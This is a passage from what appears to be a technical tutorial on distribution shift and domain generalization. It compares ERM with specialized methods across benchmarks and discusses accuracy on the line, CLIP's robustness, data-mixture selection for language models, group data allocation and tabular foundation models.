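The specialized method that ties with ERM++ on the transformer also adjusts itself using test data. Part of the 17.5-point improvement over ERM must come from the change of pretrained weights, so it doesn't measure tuning alone. The ResNet results are more informative. There, MIRO, which keeps features close to their pretrained values, adds 1.7 points to ERM but only 0.5 to ERM++, so better ordinary training can provide much of what MIRO adds to ERM.

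### The 2026 benchmarks

Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran more than 410,000 experiments on recognizing activities such as walking or climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. They tested models on a dataset not used in training and, separately, on a new phone position on the body. None of 12 alternatives to the ERM objective significantly outperformed it in either test. ERM++ came closest on new datasets, but its 0.8-point gain could be due to chance. V-REx averaged 4.6 points below ERM across all the settings they tried.

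Changes to other parts of the system helped more. A network whose filters adapt to each input (dynamic domain generalization, or DDG) raised accuracy on new datasets by 1.4 points. Combining it with ERM++ raised accuracy by 2.9 points, from 67.6% to 70.5%. On new phone positions, the best combination also included pretraining on unlabelled sensor data and raised accuracy by 4.9 points, to 52.5%. The results for these two combinations are probably somewhat too high, because Napoli and Borin ranked 260 combinations by their accuracy on the test data and reported the best ones. But the top ten combinations on new datasets all included DDG, which is unlikely to be luck.

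Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several types of input, such as video and sound. They conclude that specialized methods offer only marginal gains over ERM, but their own results are more favourable than that for some tasks:

| Task and inputs | ERM | Best specialized method | Trained on target data |
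|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, from video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |
| Actions of people, animals and cartoons, from video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Kitchen actions, from video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Motor faults, from vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |

The best method changes with the task. MBCD ranks first in the kitchen row but last on motor faults, where it scores below ERM. A developer who chose a method by its results on one task could easily lose accuracy on another.

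### Why the gains are so small

One explanation is that the data do not fit the methods' assumptions. Zhu and colleagues point out that in the usual image benchmarks, one classifier is close to the best in every environment, so invariance methods have no unstable relationship to remove. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made a similar observation, with Colored MNIST as the exception among their datasets. Tabular data often has the opposite problem, because a missing column can leave no stable relationship to find. ERM does comparatively well in both cases.

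Averages over datasets can also hide gains of this kind. Ye (2022), in *OoD Bench*, sorted image benchmarks by whether the main shift is the appearance of features absent from the training data or a change in the correlation between features and labels. Algorithms that did well on one kind of shift had limited success on the other.

A second explanation is that the benchmarks have too few environments. *NICO* (Zhang, 2023) points out that three popular DomainBed datasets have only four each. Holding one back leaves three for training, and many combinations of shortcuts could look stable across so few. Consistent with this, *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) found that many algorithms learned features that looked alike across the training environments but not in the unseen one. It also found cases where features became more alike across all environments but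 less useful in the unseen one, a problem that more environments might not fix.

Model selection may also hide gains. In the activity study, Napoli and Borin compared models saved at different points in training. For systems that changed the objective, the network and the pretraining together, selecting models on source data achieved only 53% of the gain available from selecting on target data when the dataset was new, and 26% when the phone's position was new. Better selection rules could therefore help more than another training objective. This explanation is weak for DomainBed, where even selecting on test data gave the specialized methods almost no lead outside Colored MNIST.

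Finally, ERM may already learn the features it needs. In the last-layer experiments on Waterbirds, it had already learned bird shapes. More training data can also help it learn useful features. In one Colored MNIST experiment by Zhou and colleagues, with 500 training images, IRM scored 72%, ERM 69%, and a model trained on grey images, which cannot use colour, 82%. With 2,000 images, they scored 91%, 90% and 93%. Pretraining supplies features too, although *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that the image model CLIP loses most of its advantage in new domains when its pretraining data contain only one kind of image.

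These explanations are compatible, and different ones probably apply to different benchmarks. For the standard image datasets, the first explanation seems most important, because it explains why specialized methods gain so little even when researchers choose the settings on test data.

### Accuracy on the line

Researchers often find that models with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy, and that plotting one against the other gives roughly a straight line. This pattern is called accuracy on the line. If it holds, a developer who wants a model that works well on the target data can choose the one with the highest source accuracy.

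Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy across the tasks and methods in TableShift. Source accuracy and the change in outcome frequencies together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy. However, the analysis pools all 15 tasks, so part of the correlation arises because some outcomes are easier to predict in both source and target data. In the WhyShift data, source and target accuracy are less closely related for pairs with a strong Y|X-shift.

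The core-and-shortcut example shows why. The table gives the accuracy of models that follow the shortcut in some random share of cases and the core feature in the rest, depending on how reliable the shortcut is in the test data.

| Reliability of the shortcut | Never follows shortcut | Follows it half the time | Always follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (pooled training data) | 75% | 80% | 85% |
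| 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 80% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 75% | 42.5% | 10% |

When the shortcut is 80% reliable in the test data, the models rank in the same order as in training, and the one that relies most on the shortcut performs best. The ranking reverses only if the shortcut's reliability falls below 75%, the reliability of the core feature. So even when a shortcut is considerably less reliable in the test data than in training, models that rely on it can still perform better.

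### Can the benchmarks reveal an advantage?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that ERM's success on many benchmarks is not evidence against methods that remove shortcuts, because shortcuts still help in those test sets. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a test set to reveal that a model relies on shortcuts. An earlier paper by Salaudeen, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states the main requirement, which is that the shortcut's correlation with the label must reverse or become sufficiently weak in the test data.

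Nobody can check that requirement directly without knowing the shortcuts, but when it holds, accuracy on the line disappears. The proposed test is therefore to train many models, measure each one's accuracy in the source and the target, and treat a strong positive correlation between the two as a sign that the benchmark cannot measure robustness to shortcuts. When Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues applied this test to leading benchmarks, most datasets failed. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the audit covered datasets from both DomainBed and WILDS, and repeats the researchers' advice not to average results across datasets. Averaging can hide a large gain on one dataset, as in DomainBed, where IRM's 11.7-point lead on Colored MNIST under test-data selection becomes 0.3 points in the overall average.

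The test works better for rejecting benchmarks than for approving them. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to break the correlation. A benchmark could therefore pass the test without measuring what its designers intended.

If we selected only benchmarks in which shortcuts fail, we would learn which methods resist shortcuts, but not how often developers need such methods. If a benchmark faithfully reproduces a real deployment and shows accuracy on the line, ERM is a sensible choice for that deployment, whatever shortcuts it uses. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural events that disrupt the usual correlations, such as a pandemic. Tests based on these events would at least be realistic.

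A good average can also hide serious failures. Imagine three models with source accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90%. They score 70%, 80% and 90% on half of the target cases, and 70%, 68% and 66% on the other half. Their overall target accuracies are 70%, 74% and 78%, which rise in a straight line with source accuracy, even though the model with the highest source accuracy does worst on the second half. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced OODSelect, a method that searches for subsets where higher source accuracy goes with lower target accuracy. In widely used benchmarks, they found some that made up more than half of the test set.

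The method searches for examples on which the ranking reverses, so finding a few proves little. Large subsets whose members share a recognizable trait are better evidence. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity. A hospital with many such patients would choose the wrong model if it relied on average performance.

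### Where gains recur

Gains over ERM are most dependable when one strong shortcut fails for a known group and the evaluation measures performance on that group, as on Waterbirds and CelebA. Zhou and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that the shortcuts in these datasets vary widely in only a few directions, whereas the shifts in DomainBed tend to be subtle and spread over many features.

Some gains also recur without group labels. In the multimodal benchmark by Dong and colleagues, three methods (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) trained on several environments had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten combinations of dataset and input types. MOOSA's lead ranged from 1.0 to 8.3 points. Eight of the ten combinations use the same two video datasets, which weakens this evidence, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation. MOOSA also trains the network on additional tasks, such as predicting features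 of one type of input from another, so its advantage need not come from any assumption about which relationships are stable.

Researchers still regularly report larger gains for new methods. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports state-of-the-art results for a method that handles changes in outcome frequencies and in the appearance of each class at the same time. The method addresses a weakness of feature alignment, which does not correct for changes in how common each outcome is. The history of DomainBed is a reason to wait for a comparison that tunes ERM equally well.

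Even the clearest gains can leave most of the problem unsolved. On motor faults, MOOSA raised accuracy from 69.9% to 78.2%, while a model trained on data from the target conditions reached 99.9%.

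## When does changing the data help more than changing the algorithm?

The results on motor faults suggest that better data can help more than a better training objective. The best-known evidence comes from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. It kept far more of its accuracy on unusual images than earlier models did, and later experiments showed that most of this advantage came from its training images.

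### Effective robustness

When accuracy on the line holds, a good target score may only mean that a model is better all round. Effective robustness corrects for this. It is the target accuracy beyond what source accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc_Q(f) − β(acc_P(f)),

where β is a curve fitted to the source and target accuracies of standard models.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) use this measure in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* to compare models on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs, and on shifted versions of it. One of these, ImageNetV2, is a new test set that researchers built by closely following the original procedure. Most standard models score about 12 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, while CLIP scores 6 points lower. If a standard model and CLIP both score 75% on ImageNet, the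 standard model scores 63% on ImageNetV2 and CLIP scores 69%, so CLIP's effective robustness is 6 points. The tutorial by Liu and colleagues lists gains of 35 to 74 points on four other test sets. The largest gain is on photographs that the test's designers selected because a standard network misclassified them, which exaggerates the gap.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be useless. Random guessing, for example, loses no accuracy under a shift.

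### What made CLIP robust

CLIP learned to match about 400 million images from the web with their captions. To classify a new image, it picks the class whose description fits it best. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so Fang and colleagues examined five possible causes separately.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | Earlier studies trained on random subsets | None, although accuracy fell |
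| Captions in training | Models trained with captions or with class labels on the same 463,622 images | None |
| Wording of the class descriptions | Over a hundred experiments with different wordings | No more than mixing in random guesses |
| Contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together | Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet | Little or none |
| Source of the images | Photographs from the website Flickr instead of ImageNet | Clear improvement |

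In the Flickr experiment, Fang and colleagues also trained a model that used almost no language. It learned first from the images alone, then from class names that a simple text search found in 11% of the captions. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on the same collection. They conclude that captions help indirectly, by letting developers use varied images without paying anyone to label them.

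A later experiment suggests that captions may also help directly. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles. Both became more robust as the mixture became more varied, but CLIP was consistently the more robust of the two.

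### More sources can dilute the best one

Even if variety helps, combining every available source may not be the best choice. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six collections of images and captions and found that none was best under every shift. Images from the stock-photo company Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while those from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on objects in unusual positions.

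Nguyen and colleagues combined 7.5 million examples from Flickr with 7.5 million from LAION, a large collection of web images. Effective robustness was higher than with the worse source alone but lower than with the better one. It stayed between those two levels when they doubled the dataset by using all 30 million examples. Changing the ratio of the sources moved effective robustness smoothly from one level to the other.

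Training a separate model on each of two sources and averaging their predictions gave nearly the same effective robustness as training one model on both. A developer can therefore estimate how a new source would affect robustness without retraining on the whole mixture.

### Whether the target was ever new

CLIP's training data contained drawings, so its accuracy on drawings may not reflect generalization from photographs to a new style. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* estimates that at least 7.9% of a 200-million-image version of LAION consists of renditions, such as drawings and paintings, compared with about 0.4% of ImageNet. An earlier study removed training images that closely resembled the test images and found that CLIP still did well, but the remaining data included about 11 million renditions.

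The researchers therefore trained CLIP on 57 million images that a classifier had identified as photographs, and compared it with models trained on other sets of the same size. They also removed images in the wrong style from the test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
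| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Training on more photographs did not close the gap between the two models. With anywhere from 4 million to 57 million training images, the model trained only on photographs had about 40% of the other model's accuracy on most rendition tests.

Variety helps only partly with styles that are truly absent from the training data. When Kempf and colleagues tested models on sketches of certain objects, accuracy was 19.5% after training almost entirely on photographs, 30.1% after adding every other style except sketches, and 44.3% after including sketches of the tested objects. Variety alone therefore provided less than half of the possible gain.

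Adding only part of the missing style could slightly reduce accuracy. It fell from 30.1% to 28.1% when the training data included sketches of some objects but not of the tested ones. The model may have learned that every sketch shows one of the objects it had seen sketched in training. Sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers instead raised accuracy to 36.9%.

Later training on narrower data can undo some of the robustness. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 68.4% to 81.3% but lowered its accuracy on renditions from 77.6% to 65.6%. WiSE-FT, which averages the parameters of the original and fine-tuned models, reached 82.5% on ImageNet and 75.1% on renditions. Changing the algorithm therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost on renditions.

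For language models, it is even harder to know whether a test is new to the model. Zhao warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, then fail when users' goals or ways of interacting with it change. New laws, software tools and dialects also keep appearing after training ends.

### Choosing the mixture for a language model

The training text for a language model comes from sources such as web pages, books and computer code, and developers have to decide how much to take from each. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for this in *DoReMi*, which treats each source as a group:

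1. Train a small reference model with some initial set of weights.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO. Raise the weight of a source when the proxy's loss on it is well above the reference model's.
3. Average each source's weight over the whole of the proxy's training.
4. Train the large model with ordinary training on data sampled in those proportions.

Comparing the proxy's loss with the reference model's keeps text that is inherently hard to predict from dominating the domain weights. Suppose the reference model has a loss of 3.0 on web text and 1.2 on code, and the proxy has 3.1 and 1.5. Ordinary group DRO would favour web text, which has the higher loss. DoReMi favours code, because the proxy's loss is 0.3 above the reference's there and only 0.1 above it on web text.

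Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose how heavily to weight each data source when training a model with 8 billion. On The Pile, a public collection of 22 text sources, the new weights raised average accuracy on downstream tasks by 6.5 percentage points over the default weights. The model also needed 2.6 times fewer training steps to match the final accuracy of one trained with the default weights.

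A mixing law instead predicts the loss for every possible mixture. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, use the formula

Lᵢ(r) = cᵢ + kᵢ · exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼ rⱼ),

where Lᵢ is the loss on text of type i and rⱼ is the share of source j in the training data. The numbers cᵢ, kᵢ and tᵢⱼ come from fitting the formula to small training runs. A negative tᵢⱼ means that source j helps with text of type i.

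If the loss on code is 1.0 + 1.5 × exp(−3r), where r is the share of code in the training data, raising r from 0 to 10% lowers the loss by 0.39, but raising it from 10% to 20% lowers the loss by only 0.29. The best mixture balances these diminishing returns across all the types of text that matter. With weights chosen this way, a model with a billion parameters matched one trained for 48% more steps on the default mixture.

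These comparisons use default weights as the baseline, but simple rules are harder to beat. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Aioli* that no earlier method consistently beat taking equal amounts from every source. In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) compared nine existing approaches and found that rules based on the amount of text in each source beat both hand-chosen and learned mixtures.

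One likely reason is that learned weights don't always account for how much text a source contains. If a source has 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and makes up 10% of a trillion-token training run, the model reads it ten times, and text becomes less useful with repetition. Learning the weights can still help, since both papers propose learned methods that did better than the simple rules in their own tests.

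### Deciding which groups to collect

When the groups are known, the usual advice is to collect equal numbers of examples from each. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, a November 2026 study from Purdue University, examines when this is necessary. It models a core feature and a shortcut, each normally distributed around a mean that depends on its true value. The separability of each feature, m₁ for the core and m₂ for the shortcut, is the distance between its means relative to the noise.

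The best linear classifier for a given mixture gives the shortcut some weight τ relative to the core feature and has an offset b, which favours the more common label. For a group with label y (+1 or −1), its accuracy is

Φ((m₁ ± τm₂ + yb) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The sign is plus when the shortcut agrees with the label and minus when it disagrees. The table applies this to the Waterbirds task with m₁ = m₂ = 2, treating the background as the shortcut. In all three mixtures, half the birds are waterbirds, so b = 0.

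| Waterbirds on water / on land | Landbirds on water / on land | Weight on background | Accuracy, usual background | Accuracy, unusual background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% / 5% | 5% / 45% | 0.39 | 96.7% | 78.7% |
| 40% / 10% | 40% / 10% | 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 25% / 25% | 25% / 25% | 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% |

The second mixture works as well as the balanced one despite being very uneven, because water is equally common behind both kinds of bird and so carries no information about the label. Balancing 100 such images would require 60 more and bring no improvement in this model. With real data, a group that makes up 10% of the images must also contain enough examples to learn from, a requirement that is not part of the theory.

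The researchers calculated average accuracy over the four groups for 117,649 mixtures. The balanced mixture scored 92.1%, and a tenth of all the mixtures scored above 91.8%.

To decide what to collect next, they treat average group accuracy A as a function of three proportions: the share of positive labels, and the share of each label's examples in which the shortcut agrees with it. Changing a proportion changes τ and b, which in turn change the accuracy of every group. By the chain rule,

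∂A/∂p = (∂A/∂τ)(∂τ/∂p) + (∂A/∂b)(∂b/∂p)

for each proportion p. The three derivatives together form the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the mixture raises A fastest. This direction often differs from the one towards equal groups, most of all when nearly all the examples have the same label. For real data, the researchers estimate the separabilities from earlier training results. If the estimates are poor, they can use only the signs of the derivatives.

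They tested this on two image datasets they generated and on subsets of CelebA and CivilComments. From three starting mixtures, and with the same number of examples added or removed, following the gradient improved average group accuracy more than moving towards balance. But they chose starting mixtures where their theory predicted a large difference, so the usual benefit is probably smaller.

The method can also set the target mixture for resampling existing data. In one Waterbirds experiment, repeating examples until the groups were equal barely changed worst-group accuracy, from 37.6% to 36.6%. Repeating them to match the mixture found using the gradient raised it to 54.1%.

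### What each kind of data can repair

Collecting more from rare groups works when the relationship between inputs and outcomes is the same in the source and the target. If the relationship has changed, even unlimited source data cannot show the new one. Let μ_P(x) and μ_Q(x) be the average outcomes for inputs x in the source and the target. With enough source data and a flexible model, ERM with squared error learns μ_P, and its error on the target is

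E_Q[(Y − μ_P(X))²] = E_Q[(Y − μ_Q(X))²] + E_Q[(μ_Q(X) − μ_P(X))²].

The first term is noise that no model using these inputs can remove. The second is the error added by the Y|X-shift, and it does not depend on the amount of source data.

In the rent example, a model trained only on Manhattan flats overestimates the average rent in Pittsburgh by about $2,000, and a million more Manhattan listings would not reduce this error. If rents in Pittsburgh have a standard deviation of $300, the average of 36 local listings is typically within about $50 of the truth. Source data are still useful when the shift is small. If the two cities' averages differed by only $50, unlimited Manhattan data would give an estimate about as accurate as one from 36 Pittsburgh listings.

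The table matches three things a developer could pay for with the shifts they can repair.

| Purchase | What it can repair | When it does not help |
|---|---|---|
| More examples from rare groups | Subpopulation shift, and X-shift towards inputs that are scarce in the source | The relationship within the group has changed |
| Labelled target examples | Y\|X-shift, and X-shift towards inputs the source lacks | The target changes again before the labels arrive |
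| A missing variable | Y\|X-shift caused by a change in that variable's distribution | The source contains only one of its values, or nobody can record it for new cases |

For an X-shift, the new examples can come from outside the target. If age affects employment in the same way everywhere, a model can learn about older people in one state from labelled data on older people in another. Adding a missing variable can cost less than collecting new examples. In Puerto Rico, adding a language column that was already in the census survey recovered most of the lost accuracy. But a city column would not help a model trained only on data from Manhattan, because every row would have the same value.

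In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) compared such choices for data that change over time. They trained CatBoost, a method that combines decision trees, on earlier periods and tested it on later ones. The table gives the AUC.

| Training data | 8 synthetic datasets | 10 real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier periods, no date column | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Latest period only | 0.68 | 0.75 |
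| All earlier periods, with a date column | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The synthetic datasets had stronger shifts on average than the real ones. On the synthetic datasets, discarding the older data helped, but keeping them with a date column helped more. On the real datasets, keeping the older data was better than discarding them, and the date column made almost no difference.

### Models pretrained on many tables

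A tabular foundation model is meant to reduce the need for data by learning from many tables in advance. TabPFN, for example, was trained on millions of synthetic tables. It takes a labelled dataset and some unlabelled rows as input and predicts the missing labels without further training.

Helli and colleagues changed the synthetic tables to teach the network to handle drift. Each table comes from a random causal model, and a second random model changes the strength of a few of its relationships over time. After training on about 30 million such tables, the network can use the dates in a real dataset to estimate how the relationships in the data are changing and extend the trend.

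Across all 18 datasets, the model's accuracy in later periods was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest alternative. Most of this gain came from the synthetic datasets, where accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.4%. On the real datasets, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.6% and AUC hardly changed, from 0.820 to 0.822, but the predicted probabilities became more reliable, with average calibration error falling from 0.083 to 0.062. Real changes may be less regular than those in the synthetic tables. The model also suits only small and moderate datasets, because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of rows.

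Pretrained models can still perform poorly on rare groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) tested TabPFN-3 on five common datasets, with groups defined by the label and another attribute. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 47.9%, barely above the 46.0% of XGBoost, which is not pretrained.

A simulation showed a likely reason. TabPFN predicts by giving each labelled row some attention and adding up the attention for each label. For a new case from a common group, typically 97% of the attention went to rows from the same group, compared with only 23% for a case from a rare group.

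Their October 2026 method, DR-TFM, adjusts this attention. It clusters the training rows within each label, treats the clusters as groups, and retrains 0.016% of the model's parameters with group DRO. In the simulation, the share of attention that rare cases gave to their own group rose to 56%.

| Test | TabPFN, worst group | DR-TFM, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Five common datasets | 47.9% | 72.6% |
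| Income, same state | 66.8% | 71.1% |
| Income, new state | 64.2% | 68.3% |

The training objective explains most of the gain on the five datasets. Fine-tuning the whole model in the ordinary way gave a worst-group accuracy of 48.0%, while fine-tuning it with group DRO gave 69.0%. Part of the improvement probably comes from correcting for rare labels, since every cluster contains only one label. Average accuracy over the groups also rose, from 73.8% to 79.3%. Four other tabular foundation models gained 15 to 22 points on their worst groups.

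In Massachusetts, worst-group accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.9%, a loss that the same-state average does not show. The original model's worst group there was only 6 points below its group average, compared with 18 in Arizona and 14 in Michigan, so robust training had less room to improve the result. The method is quick to try, taking about 24 seconds per dataset, compared with 5 for TabPFN alone and 214 for ordinary fine-tuning.

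### When the right data cannot be had

Web images and text cost little per example, but many applications need data from hospitals, road tests or experiments. According to the tutorial, collecting data takes time as well as money. For example, by the time a lender knows which of this year's borrowers default, the economy may have changed.

Some data cannot be collected at any price. Next year's cases have not happened yet, so Helli and colleagues simulate possible changes instead. A decision can also determine which outcomes anyone observes. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so more records of past loans would not show whether the people it always rejects would repay. It could approve a few of them at random, but it would lose money on those who default. A hospital usually cannot withhold a treatment just to learn what would happen without it.
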